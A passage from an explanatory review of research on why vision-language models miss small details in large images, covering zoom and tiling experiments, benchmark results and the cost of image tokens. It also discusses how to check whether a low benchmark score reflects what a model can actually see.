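| Add a crop of the source image at that larger size | More tokens and new pixels | 100%, by definition | 0%, by definition |

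The largest improvement comes from enlarging pixels the model had already received. Crops of the same size from the source and the received image fixed almost exactly the same failures, because shrinking the source crop makes the two nearly identical. Repeating the region's tokens hardly helped. Removing the image's other tokens fixed more failures, but keeping only a random region's tokens fixed roughly half to two-thirds as many, so many of these successes were probably lucky guesses.

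Enlarging the relevant region fixed 47–73% of the failures at the 17-fold reduction, depending on the model and benchmark, while enlarging a random region fixed 1–3%. In one of the fixed cases, a person can see in the small crop that a bag is purple, but Qwen2.5-VL named the colour only after the researchers enlarged the same pixels.

### How often a failure needed new pixels

Several second looks can fix the same failure, so Ge and colleagues assigned each failure to the least demanding look that worked where the random region did not. Reusing existing tokens counts as the least demanding, followed by isolating the region, enlarging received pixels and fetching new pixels. The table gives approximate shares in percent, averaged over the models, for first looks with about 17 times and 4 times fewer pixels than the source.

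| Cheapest fix | V\*Bench, 17× | V\*Bench, 4× | ZoomBench, 17× | ZoomBench, 4× | TextVQA, 17× | TextVQA, 4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tokens | 13 | 24 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 17 |
| Isolation | 22 | 28 | 15 | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| Enlarging received pixels | 42 | 35 | 32 | 29 | 35 | 41 |
| New pixels | 23 | 12 | 41 | 23 | 50 | 23 |

New pixels were necessary for 23–50% of the failures at the 17-fold reduction and 12–23% at the 4-fold reduction. These are upper estimates because they include every failure that was not shown to be fixable without new pixels. The shares for enlarging understate how often it works, because failures that isolation also fixed are counted under isolation.

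The groups of less resource-intensive fixes are also less distinct than their labels imply. Keeping only the region's tokens counts as reuse, not isolation, even though it removes the background inside the language model. The groups classify fixes by the resources they need and only partly correspond to the four explanations.

The effect of image size is robust. For 304 questions, zooming in corrected the same model's answer at both reductions. Among these, the share that needed new pixels fell from 45% at the 17-fold reduction to 16% at the 4-fold one. Ninety-three questions moved to a less demanding group, and only five moved the other way. In a statistical model of all the benchmarks, each doubling of the reduction multiplied the odds of needing new pixels by about 1.5.

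On V\*Bench and ZoomBench, the target's size didn't predict whether fixing a failure required new pixels, but small targets more often needed enlarging. So shrinking the image determined whether the detail survived, and the model had more trouble reading the surviving detail when the target was small.

The grouping also barely depended on which random regions the researchers chose. When they repeated the analysis with new random regions, 95% of the V\*Bench and ZoomBench failures and 99% of the TextVQA failures stayed in the same group.

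### How much enlargement helps

Ge and colleagues also varied the enlargement, from none to 32 times per side. For objects, enlarging the pixels the model had received kept helping up to 6 to 12 times their original size per side, depending on the model and benchmark. At the 17-fold reduction, the region around a V\*Bench target typically covered four tokens. Enlarging it 6 to 12 times per side raises that to 144 to 576 tokens.

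Enlarging source crops beyond their native size also helped. At this reduction, a source crop shows all its detail at about 4 times the region's size in the first look. Enlarging it to 8 times adds no information, but it fixed another 8 to 27% of the object failures. The models therefore had too few tokens even when they had every pixel the camera recorded.

With text, by contrast, enlarging the pixels the model had received stopped helping at about 4 times, and much larger enlargements hurt. On regions small enough to test at every size, going from 8 to 32 times lost 16 to 18 percentage points. Crops from the source image fixed about 90% of the text failures at only 3 times the size. Letters apparently depend on fine detail that is lost when the image is shrunk and that enlargement can't restore, while an object's colour or general shape often survives.

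The main experiment limited how much the text could be enlarged. At the smallest image size, a crop could have only 64 tokens, so the typical text region grew 3 to 3.4 times per side, compared with 7 to 8 times on V\*Bench. Without this limit, 68–94% of all failures at the 17-fold reduction could be fixed without new pixels, counting a failure as fixable if any enlargement, or any look that needed less compute, worked. This gives each failure up to 11 chances, but chance explains little of the result, because enlarging a random region with just as many chances fixed only 2–14%.

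Ge and colleagues suggest that an automatic system should first enlarge the pixels it has received, then fetch the source only if the model remains unsure. In a test on V\*Bench and ZoomBench, a rule that stopped once the model gave its answer a probability of at least 90% kept 81–98% of the corrections and fetched new pixels for 36–68% of the failures. This could reduce data transfer when the source is hard to retrieve. A user who has the file can just as well crop the source directly, which supplies the pixels and the tokens together.

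### Why the earlier studies disagreed

How much the images are shrunk accounts for much of the conflict between the rival explanations. Liu and colleagues ran their masking test on V\*Bench, whose photographs Qwen2.5-VL can receive at or near full size. Few pixels were missing, so removing the background had a good chance of fixing a wrong answer. Ge and colleagues likewise found that isolation and reuse fixed most failures near full resolution. When InternVL3's first look at V\*Bench images had 2.8 times fewer pixels than the source, none of its failures needed new pixels.

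Dragonfly's test involved a moderate reduction, since a 336-pixel image has a quarter as many pixels as a 672-pixel one. At a 4-fold reduction, Ge and colleagues also found that enlarging the pixels the model had received corrected most failures. Missing pixels are a more likely explanation when images are shrunk further or the text in them is small, and they accounted for half of the TextVQA failures at the smallest image size.

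The same calculation gives a rough estimate for commercial services. Claude receives an average V\*Bench photo at full size, but only about 1/7 of the pixels in an average 8K image from HR-Bench and about 1/13 of those in the 48-megapixel drone photo. OpenAI's "high" setting keeps about 1/19 of the drone photo's pixels. Missing pixels should therefore cause a much larger share of the errors on drone photos than on V\*Bench. The exact percentages may not carry over, because Ge and colleagues tested only open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and newer models need fewer tokens per object.

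### The models were told where to look

In the main experiments, the researchers took each region from the benchmark's own labels. The results therefore show what a model needs once someone has found the right region for it, though finding that region can be the harder task.

Ge and colleagues tested this by asking each model to mark the region needed to answer the question. At the 17-fold reduction, the models' boxes covered the centre of the true region for only 19–62% of the questions. Qwen2.5-VL gave no box for 38% of the V\*Bench questions. When the researchers repeated the eight second looks with the models' own boxes, 33–78% of the previously corrected failures remained uncorrected, even with a crop from the source image.

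This limits the claim that models can locate the relevant part of an image. A model that attends more to the right region, on average over many questions, can't necessarily report that region's location accurately enough for a useful crop. Asking for a box may also underestimate what a model could find by other means. HiDe used attention maps to improve V\*Bench scores considerably, although those photographs had lost little detail.

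The study excludes many wrong answers because zooming in didn't fix them. At the 17-fold reduction, Qwen2.5-VL answered 22.2% of the ZoomBench questions correctly and confidently from the full image, and still only 38.9% with the correct crop. The four competing explanations concern the answers that zooming in corrected, and are less useful for explaining the 61% of questions that the model still didn't answer correctly and confidently.

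### A blue banana and a yellow answer

Repeating existing tokens rarely fixed an answer in these experiments. This is compatible with Veikherman and colleagues' estimate that most errors involve evidence the model had encoded. Many of the targets in the zoom experiments covered only a few tokens of a heavily reduced image, and repeating existing tokens fixed a larger share of the failures when targets were bigger or the image was less reduced. A trained probe can also extract information that the model still wouldn't use if the tokens were repeated.

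More direct evidence requires changing what happens inside the model. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures altered to conflict with common knowledge, such as a blue banana. A model that answers "yellow" may not have detected the blue, or it may have detected it and still answered from prior knowledge about bananas.

One study tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 493 pictures with unusual colours and 727 with unusual sizes. Simple probes could detect the true colour from early layers onwards, about equally well whether the model answered correctly or not. How strongly the model had encoded the colour barely predicted its answer. The answer depended on how far the true colour (e.g. "blue") outscored the usual one (e.g. "yellow") in the last layer.

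The researchers then took the model's internal state from an image of an ordinary yellow banana and inserted it while the model was processing the blue one. In the nine models tested, 60–84% of the answers changed to "yellow". Replacing only the state of the image tokens had nearly the same effect in most models, while replacing the text tokens had almost none. The answer therefore depends on the information in the image tokens.

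The swap doesn't show that a model can be made to use evidence it has ignored. The inserted state always came from a yellow banana and contained no evidence of blue, so it is unsurprising that no answer changed from "yellow" to "blue", a result the researchers stress.

The study tested whether adding a correction to the models' internal state would push them towards the image. In three models that already answered 84–88% of the colour questions correctly, the best settings raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points, a net gain of 4 to 11 pictures out of 293. This is a small but real sign that the encoded colour was usable. The results are little guide to how models handle fine detail, because the questions concern obvious properties of whole objects.

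### Text that models can read but don't use

Text is a more practical test because a researcher can ask the model to read it out. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that appear when a tiny resize changes how the software divides an image into tiles. Making an image one pixel taller or shorter can switch MiniCPM-V-4.5, an open model, from four tiles to two.

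Across seven models and four benchmarks, resizes that changed the layout of tiles or tokens switched answers between right and wrong more often than equally small resizes that didn't, by an average of 5.6 percentage points. Changing the layout without changing the image also altered answers, so the one-pixel difference in the image wasn't the main cause.

The researchers collected 300 errors that they could correct by changing only the layout. They kept the visual tokens that had led to each wrong answer and told the model what to read, describing the relevant field or its location where necessary. In 178 cases (59.3%), the model then read out the complete target text. In one photograph, MiniCPM had answered "1" when the correct number was 24. When directed to the right place, it read "24" below the name "LOPEZ" and, given that reading, answered the original question correctly.

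Lin and colleagues also blocked LLaVA-NeXT's language model from accessing the tokens that showed the target text, and subtracted the effect of blocking an equal number of other tokens.

| Task | Layout that gave a correct answer | Layout that gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the original question | 82.1% of answers changed | 38.5% of answers changed |
| Reading the text on request | 71.8% of readings failed | 74.4% of readings failed |

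A wrong answer is likely to depend less on the text that contains the right one, so the top row mostly describes the failure. The bottom row is more informative because it shows that, when asked to, the model drew on the target text just as much under the bad layout as under the good one. The layout therefore hadn't made the text inaccessible.

With further help, the models answered 97.2% of the 178 questions correctly, counting a question as solved if any kind of help worked. Asking the model to check its answer recovered 18.5%. Pointing to the target raised the total to 36.5%, and having the model read before answering raised it to 82.6%. The final step to 97.2% used the known answers or other annotations to select the best parts of the model's output, which a user couldn't do.

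The 59.3% also doesn't apply to errors in general, because the sample included only errors that a different layout could fix. This favours cases where the text was legible, but the model still couldn't read out the full text in 122 of the 300 cases.

### Reading the text aloud

In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) tested models on images with no background and no irrelevant text to search through. Each of the 300 images contained only the passages needed to answer one question, printed in letters about 6 pixels tall. Shi then enlarged the images until the letters were 9, 15 and 24 pixels tall. Enlarging an image adds no detail, but it does add tokens in most of the models. Each model answered from the original text, from the image, and from its own transcript of the image. Shi counted a question as recognised if the correct answer appeared word for word in a separate transcript.

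At 15 pixels, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised the evidence for 84% of the questions. It answered 66.4% of those questions correctly from its own transcript but only 55.7% from the image. Most of its wrong answers were other names or numbers from the same passages, so it had usually read the text correctly and picked the wrong item.

A larger language model didn't close the gap between transcript and image. From the 2-billion-parameter to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, recognition rose from 62% to 88%, but the gap stayed between 10.7 and 14.0 points.

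On questions that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from the original text, using more tokens to enlarge the letters from 9 to 15 pixels raised recognition from 49% to 86%. Going from 15 to 24 pixels, which takes 2.6 times as many tokens, barely improved recognition, but the model's accuracy when answering from the image rose from 64% to 81%. Enlarging thus seems to help first by making text recognisable and then by making it easier to use. In some of the failures that enlarging fixed in the zoom experiments, the model may already have recognised the evidence, so "too few tokens" and "encoded but unused" can describe the same error.

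Models that write out their reasoning before answering had little or no gap, and their reasoning usually quoted the text. When Shi made two of them answer immediately, gaps of 11 and 13 points appeared. When given transcripts they had written without seeing the question, the two models recovered about two-thirds of what the reasoning had added.

Shi also edited the reasoning and gave it back to the models. Shortened versions kept most of the benefit if they still contained the answer and none if they didn't. To test whether the models were just repeating the answer they were handed, Shi gave them a single name or number as their entire reasoning. They adopted the correct one at least 90% of the time, but a wrong one from the same passage only 23% and 37% of the time, so they were evidently comparing the suggestion with the image.

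The newest models in the study had smaller gaps. GPT-6.1 scored 3.6 points higher with its transcript than with the image, and Gemini 4 showed no gap, although each was tested on only 90 questions. Working from a transcript can also lower accuracy, as it did by 8.3 points when Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions about purely pictorial parts of document pages.

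## Tiles and zoom tools: how much accuracy they recover

The V\*Bench scores of GPT-5.1 (70.2%) and o3 (95.7%) measure different things. GPT-5.1's score measures what the model can answer from a single view of the whole image. o3's score is tool-assisted, so it measures the model together with software that crops the image and uses extra tokens and time to process additional views.

In most of the zoom experiments described so far, the researchers used the benchmark's labels to choose the right region to zoom in on. A system in ordinary use has no such labels, so it must either cover the whole image with tiles or choose a region itself.

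### Five ways to send the same photo

Vohra and Xu compared these options on 601 multiple-choice questions about small details. They used all 191 questions from V\*Bench, 150 from the 8K version of HR-Bench, and 260 about satellite images and security-camera footage from MME-RealWorld. To each question they added the option "The image does not show enough detail to tell", which counts as a wrong answer, as does a rejected photo. They sent each question in up to five ways:

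- **Whole photo:** the original file at the service's default setting.
- **Highest setting:** the same file at Gemini's ultra high level. The other services have no higher setting.
- **Four tiles:** a small overview of the photo, followed by a two-by-two grid of tiles cut from the original. Neighbouring tiles overlap by a tenth.
- **Nine tiles:** the same with a three-by-three grid, used only for photos at least 4,000 pixels long. Smaller photos still get four tiles.
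- **Two-step zoom:** the model first names the region it needs. A second call then sends the overview and that region, cut from the original with a margin around it.

The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Whole photo | Four tiles | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | – |
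| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 72.2 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 78.5 | 80.5 | 83.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 70.2 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 82.2 | – |

Splitting each photo into up to nine tiles raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 points. Gemini's highest setting added only 3.7 to 5.5 points. The OpenAI models gained far more from tiles, mainly because the default setting had rejected 215 photos when they were submitted whole. Four tiles produced most of the improvement for every model.

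The gains were largest on satellite images, at 14 to 21 points for Claude and Gemini, and smallest on security-camera footage, at 2 to 11 points. On satellite images, using nine tiles raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy from 60.0% to 80.8%.

The two-step zoom did about as well as tiles while using about 40% as many image tokens. It sends three images over two calls, while tiling sends five or ten in a single call. Zoom did this well even though Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite failed to give a usable region for 13% of the questions, and for those the second call sent just the whole photo.

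Tiles improved accuracy even when the service had not shrunk the photo. On the 304 questions where Claude received the photo at full size, tiles added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Where the service had shrunk the photo, they added 16.8 and 17.2. Tiling an unshrunk photo gives the model a second copy of the object in an image with less around it, but the object has the same pixels and takes the same number of tokens as before. Vohra and Xu suggest that tiles help because a small object fills more of each tile than of the whole photo, although the full request, with both the overview and the tiles, contains more to search.

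### What models answer when the detail is lost

A wrong answer does less harm if the model gives it a low confidence score. Vohra and Xu asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every answer, and looked at the questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photo. For most of these questions, the whole photo had probably lost the necessary detail.

| Reply to the whole photo | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
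|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough detail to tell | 53% | 49% | 52% | 57% |
| Wrong, with confidence below 70 | 38% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong, with confidence of 70 or more | 9% | 5% | 48% | 43% |

All four models answered that they couldn't tell in about half the cases. In the rest, Claude mostly reported low confidence, while Gemini always reported high confidence. Some of these cases are due to chance, since 8 to 37 answers per model also changed from right to wrong when the researchers added tiles, but that is too few to explain such a large difference between the vendors.

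Gemini's overconfidence depends on the kind of question. In the eye exam, it rarely claimed to have read a code that was too small. Vohra and Xu attribute the contrast to the format, since a model has to get all five characters of a code right but can always make a plausible guess on a multiple-choice question.

Claude's reports of uncertainty are useful enough to determine when to tile a photo. A system that sends the whole photo first, and tiles it only if Claude responds that it can't tell or gives a confidence below 70, scored 72.4% with Haiku and 82.9% with Sonnet. Both scores are within 1.4 points of those from tiling every photo, and the system used only 62% to 70% as many image tokens. With Gemini, the same rule scored 2.7 to 3.7 points lower than tiling every photo.

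Predicting which photos needed tiles worked much less well. The researchers used the eye exam to estimate whether a detail 16 pixels tall would still be readable after the service's resizing. For Claude and Gemini, at least 96% of the photos passed this check and would be sent whole, which left accuracy 11 to 14 points lower than with tiling. A check for 8-pixel details recovered about half of the gain from tiling for Claude. A model's ability to read small text is evidently a poor guide to whether it can answer a question about an object in a busy scene.

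### When splitting an image is safe

Tiles can also make results worse. For the task of finding every copy of an object, Shi and colleagues worked out two conditions that, if both are met, let a user be sure that they won't. After all resizing by the user and the service, every view must show the objects at least as large as the whole image would. Neighbouring views must overlap by at least the size of one object, so that every object appears complete in some view.

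Under this condition, splitting can't lower the expected recall if the model meets two assumptions, both of which concern averages over many images:

- **More tokens do not hurt.** When the model receives the same region at a larger scale, it finds at least as many of the objects.
- **Less content does not hurt.** When the model receives only part of an image at the same scale, it finds at least as many of the objects in that part.

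By the second assumption, the model finds at least as many of the objects in a view's region when the whole image is cropped to that region without changing the scale. By the first assumption, it still finds at least as many when the crop is enlarged to the view's scale. Because the views overlap, every object is complete in at least one of them, so the model finds at least as many objects across all the views as in the whole image.

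The guarantee covers recall but not false positives, which extra views can add. Suppose an image has 20 targets, and the model finds 10 of them from the whole image, with 2 false positives. By a formula in the same paper, F1 does not fall if the extra views add at most (20 + 2) / 10 = 2.2 false positives per added hit. The guarantee also applies only to questions about one object at a time. If a question compares the positions of two objects, they may never appear in the same view.

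### What a safe split gains and costs

Shi and colleagues turned the condition into a rule. The target spans 1.5 tokens per side in each view, or more if it already did in the whole image, and neighbouring views overlap by the size of one target. They tested the rule on 34 architectural drawings and 60 images made of several floor plans, and the table shows recall.

| Model | Drawings, whole | Drawings, split | Floor plans, whole | Floor plans, split |
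|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 4 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The improvement was statistically significant in five of the ten comparisons: drawings and floor plans for both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3-VL, and drawings for Gemini 4. GPT-6.1 had almost no room to improve on the drawings, and its token budget was large enough that the rule required only one view for 49 of the 60 floor-plan images. Gains were generally largest where the targets received the fewest tokens in the whole image.

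Splitting used 3.1 to 8.6 times as many input tokens as sending the whole image. The multiple can be much higher when the objects are very small. Suppose a user wants Claude Opus 5.5 to find every 20-pixel car in the 8,000 by 6,000 pixel drone photo. For each car to span 1.5 tokens per side, a view can cover at most about 920 pixels of the photo in each direction, so the user needs 63 overlapping views. These use about 280,000 tokens and cost about $1.13, compared with two cents for the whole photo.

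A user who wants to spend less could rely on the 0.63 tokens per side that this model needed on simple test images. If the car park were as easy as those images, twelve views would be enough, using about 50,000 tokens and costing about 20 cents. To learn the colour of one particular car, the two-step zoom would need about 10,000 tokens, but only if the model can tell from the shrunken overview where to look.

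### Splits that shrink, and images that are too large

The first part of the condition is easy to break by accident. One common recipe resizes an image until the symbols are 44 pixels wide, then cuts it into 1,024-pixel tiles. On a very large drawing, this enlarged the symbols from 0.40 to about 1.4 tokens per side. On a drawing of 2,489 by 1,301 pixels, it shrank the symbols from 2.86 to 1.40 tokens per side, and GPT-5.4's recall fell from 1.00 to 0.75.

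In experiments by Shi and colleagues, recipes that shrank the symbols lowered recall in 19 of 21 model-dataset combinations, and 12 of those drops were significant. A recipe defined by pixel sizes can therefore work well on large test images but fail on small ones.

On the floor plans, the 44-pixel recipe did achieve higher recall than the safe rule, by 0.13 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.11 with Qwen3-VL, because it cut the images into much smaller views. The safe rule used as little as a ninth of the recipe's tokens. Getting the highest possible recall, rather than only avoiding a loss, may require splitting images further than the safe rule does.

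The assumptions can fail too. On 12 controlled images, the researchers compared 40 pairs of inputs for which the assumptions predict which should do better. The predicted input did significantly better in 24 pairs and significantly worse in none. In their other experiments, 4 of 89 such pairs contradicted the prediction. These are the OpenAI cases already mentioned, in which larger images lowered accuracy. They violate the first assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. A user can test a high-resolution setting before relying on it by sending a few regions at two different sizes.

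### Objects cut by the edge of a crop

If tiles don't overlap, a border can split an object between two of them. When Shi and colleagues divided their images into two-by-two grids without overlap, the borders cut through 9% to 19% of the targets.

Overlapping tiles by the size of one object requires a rough estimate of that size, which a system that answers arbitrary questions usually doesn't have. *MRD* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem of split objects in an earlier system, Retrieval-Augmented Perception. That system cuts a photograph into a fixed grid, uses a second model to score how well each crop matches the question, and passes the best crops to the vision-language model. If the grid cuts a dog into four pieces, each piece may match the word "dog" poorly, and the system may keep only one of them.

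Yang and colleagues ran the system on V\*Bench with a small LLaVA-OneVision model (0.5 billion parameters) and sorted its failures by hand. According to their results table, cut objects contributed to wrong answers on 8.9% of the questions and misleading background on 10.7%, though the paper's text swaps the two figures. Some failures had both causes.

Their remedy is to score the photograph at two crop sizes. Each large crop covers a block of small ones, and the combined score of a small crop is

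combined score = √(score of the small crop × score of the large crop around it)

Suppose each quarter of the dog scores 0.5 alone, and the large crop that contains the whole dog scores 0.8. The combined score is √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.63. A patch of brown carpet that scores 0.6 alone, inside a large crop that scores 0.5, gets a combined score of 0.55. Combining the scores therefore moves the dog ahead of the carpet into first place.

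Using two crop sizes reduced the share of questions where cut objects helped cause errors from 8.9% to 5.3%, or from about 17 questions to 10. Adding a separate object detector reduced it to 4.4%. The test used one small, old model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but any system that cuts images along fixed lines can have the same problem.

### Systems that choose their own crops

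The first systems for large photographs ran the search outside the model. SEAL, which Wu and Xie introduced together with V\*Bench, divides a photograph into quarters and uses a language model's predictions about the scene to decide which part to search next. ZoomEye treats the photograph as a tree of regions that branch into smaller ones, and follows the branches where the model is most confident of finding the answer. It works with existing models and needs no training.

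Later systems train the model itself to search. DeepEyes learns to crop through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many answers and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct ones. Mini-o3 extends this approach to searches with more steps. Makers of commercial models have since built similar tools into their products.

*Four Tokens to Find Waldo* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the step-by-step search with three fixed stages. The model first lists all the regions worth checking, then inspects enlarged crops of them in parallel, and then combines the findings. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained only four extra input tokens, which switch it from answering directly to searching.

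The table compares the scores of some of these systems, in percent, with a whole-image score for the model they build on. The ZoomEye figures come from Yang and colleagues, and the others from Wang and colleagues.

| System | Underlying model | V\*Bench, whole | V\*Bench, search | HR-Bench 8K, whole | HR-Bench 8K, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZoomEye | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 48.7 | 83.3 | 32.1 | 50.8 |
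| ZoomEye | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 63.9 | 80.6 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| DeepEyes | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 71.2 | 90.1 | 65.3 | 72.6 |
| Three-stage search | Gemma 4 4B | 76.6 | 92.0 | 67.2 | 79.4 |

LLaVA-1.5 gains the most. It shrinks every photograph to 336 pixels, so it has the most accuracy to recover. Almost all of its improvement on HR-Bench 8K came from questions about a single object, where accuracy rose from 33.0% to 65.5%. On questions that require information from several parts of the image, accuracy rose only from 31.3% to 36.0%.

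The gains also depend on which whole-image score a researcher uses as the baseline. Other groups measured up to 79.1% on V\*Bench for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model underlying DeepEyes, so DeepEyes' gain over that model could be either 11 or 19 points.

Searching an image makes answering slower. On HR-Bench 4K, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 13.5 steps and 10.2 seconds per question for ZoomEye, 4.2 steps and 5.1 seconds for DeepEyes, and 2.8 seconds for their own system. LLaVA-OneVision 7B, answering in a single pass, took 0.8 seconds.

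Shi and colleagues tested whether newer models still need a fixed grid. On large drawings, GPT-5.6 reached an F1 score of 0.97 with a zoom tool, compared with 0.91 when the researchers cut the drawings into tiles. It zoomed an average of 11.4 times per drawing, and on several drawings it started with a regular grid of crops. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.95 with the tool and 0.90 with tiles, a difference that could be due to chance.

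Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3-VL located symbols poorly with the same kind of tool, although their counts were as accurate as with tiles. Only 64% and 21% of the points they reported were close enough to a symbol, compared with 95% and 70% with tiles. The difficulty was in converting positions back to the full drawing, not in seeing the symbols. The researchers' software does this conversion for tiles, but a model that zooms has to do it itself.

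### What training with a zoom tool improves

DeepEyes has a tool and extra training that its underlying model lacks, so comparing the two models can't show whether the tool or the training raised the score. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated the two effects by testing the same model with and without the tool at 21 points during training.

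They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Only Qwen3-VL-8B had earlier training with a zoom tool. The training used about 15,000 questions, mostly about high-resolution images, and rewarded only a correct final answer. The table shows average accuracy in percent over V\*Bench, both versions of HR-Bench, and the three difficulty levels of VisualProbe, a set of visual search questions introduced with Mini-o3.

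| Model and test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, no tool | 48.4 | 53.0 |
| Before training, with the tool | 42.2 | 61.2 |
| Before training, tool described but blocked | 42.6 | 40.0 |
| After training with the tool, tested without it | 63.6 | 68.1 |
| After training without the tool, tested without it | 64.4 | 67.8 |

Both models became about 15 points more accurate at answering from a single view of the image, and it made almost no difference whether their training had included the tool. Much of a trained system's apparent improvement at zooming may therefore come from better use of the whole image.

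Ma and colleagues estimate that changes in the tool's effect made up 30% of the total change during training for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. These shares count both increases and decreases. For Qwen3-VL, the tool's advantage shrank because the model improved faster without the tool.

Before training, the zoom tool lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy. Just describing the tool in the instructions lowered it by 5.8 points, even though the model couldn't run the tool. Training made such harm rarer, and both models also turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones by zooming. They improved little on the hardest questions, those they still got wrong without the tool.

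To find out why, the researchers examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered wrongly without the tool both before and after training. With the tool, the trained model still got 370 of them wrong. It never zoomed in on the image in 271 of those cases. The researchers checked 100 of the 271 and judged that the model should have zoomed in on 82 of them. In the other 99 cases, it zoomed but chose the wrong region 52 times, had the evidence in the crop but still answered wrongly 37 times, and had the target in the crop but too small or unclear 10 times.

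A correct answer after zooming doesn't prove that the crop helped. *VisualNeedle* notes that in some benchmarks for models with image tools, corrupting the returned crops hardly changes the results. An evaluator can run the same check by having the tool return a blank or unrelated crop. If accuracy stays the same, the model must be getting its answers from the image it was first given or from the question.

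### Finding Waldo

V\*Bench is now too easy to show how well the best systems search. *VisualNeedle* is one attempt at a harder test, with 300 questions about crowded street views, bookcases, shop shelves and maps. It selects images for the number of objects and fine details they contain, because size alone doesn't make a search difficult.

WaldoBench consists of 53 pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* children's books and similar scenes, in which Waldo, a man in a red-and-white striped shirt, hides among hundreds of figures and striped decoys. He usually covers at most 0.1% of the picture. The model must give his position, and the answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true location, so random guesses almost never succeed.

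Wang and colleagues report these scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard, along with their own result.

| Model | Uses zoom | Waldo found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | No | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | No | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 37.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B with three-stage search | Yes | 53.0% |

The commercial models zoomed automatically and still missed Waldo in more than 60% of the pictures. Lost resolution is unlikely to explain all of these misses. One picture in the paper measures 2,048 by 834 pixels, which Claude Opus 4.8 would receive at full size, and 0.1% of its area is a square about 41 pixels wide. Wang and colleagues observe that the commercial models often get stuck among the decoys. In such scenes, a system can enlarge any region and still have too many plausible regions to check.

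The three-stage search looks much better, but the comparison favours it. Its training included 200 Waldo pictures, 180 of them synthetic, while the commercial models are general-purpose. The researchers also sharpened the test pictures with super-resolution software and removed boxes that someone had drawn on them, whereas the other scores come from the leaderboard. The test has only 53 pictures, so the search's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 amounts to about eight Waldos.

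Training mattered for this system. When Wang and colleagues described the three stages to Gemma 4 4B in words, without the trained tokens, it scored 32.1% on V\*Bench, compared with 76.6% for a single look. That is below the 36% expected from guessing, so the model probably failed to follow the procedure or to give a usable answer.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since these tests. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 search drawings well with a zoom tool, so the best current systems would probably score higher than 26% to 38%.

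## What a score shows about what a model can see

A model that fails a test on large photographs may be unable to perceive fine detail, but that conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The detail reached the model.
2. The question needs the detail, and the answer key is right.
3. The model failed to read the detail, and did not merely fail to find it or to report its answer properly.
4. The failure persists when the tester makes changes that leave the content alone.

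A tester can check each premise, though every check has a weakness.

### Whether the detail reached the model

The check is to work out the received image from the service's rules, calculate the object's size in it, and count the requests that failed. Rejections alone can transform a score. When Vohra and Xu sent 601 whole photos to GPT-6.1 Sol at the default setting, OpenAI's service rejected 215 of them. The model answered 305 of the other 386 questions correctly, which gives two very different results:

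305 / 386 = 79.0%

305 / (386 + 215) = 50.7%

The lower figure describes what a user gets by sending whole files, while the higher one covers only the photos the model received and may not apply to the rest. The service rejected all but six of the 150 HR-Bench photos, so the accepted ones come almost entirely from the other two benchmarks. Qwen3.8-27B scored 71.5% on all 601 questions, which falls between GPT-6.1 Sol's two figures, so which model ranks higher depends on the figure used. A fair comparison of the two models' vision would use the same 386 photos for both.

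Calculating the exact size of the image a model receives shows how many pixels it gets, but not how many the question requires. Testing whether people can answer from that same image, rather than the original, is a stronger check. If they can't, the model's failure is little evidence about its vision. If they can, the model may still have had too few visual tokens for the object, which is a limit of the model itself, though only at that image size.

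### Whether the question and the answer key are sound

Keeping only the questions that models fail makes a benchmark harder, but it can also raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys, and a model fails all 20 and 5% of the other 980. The benchmark then keeps 69 questions, and 20 of them, or 29%, are faulty. *WorldBench* (Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues, 2026) revised each of its 2,000 questions until at least one leading model got it wrong. Because of this risk, Yin and colleagues reviewed all the questions several times and had outside volunteers audit a sample of 100.

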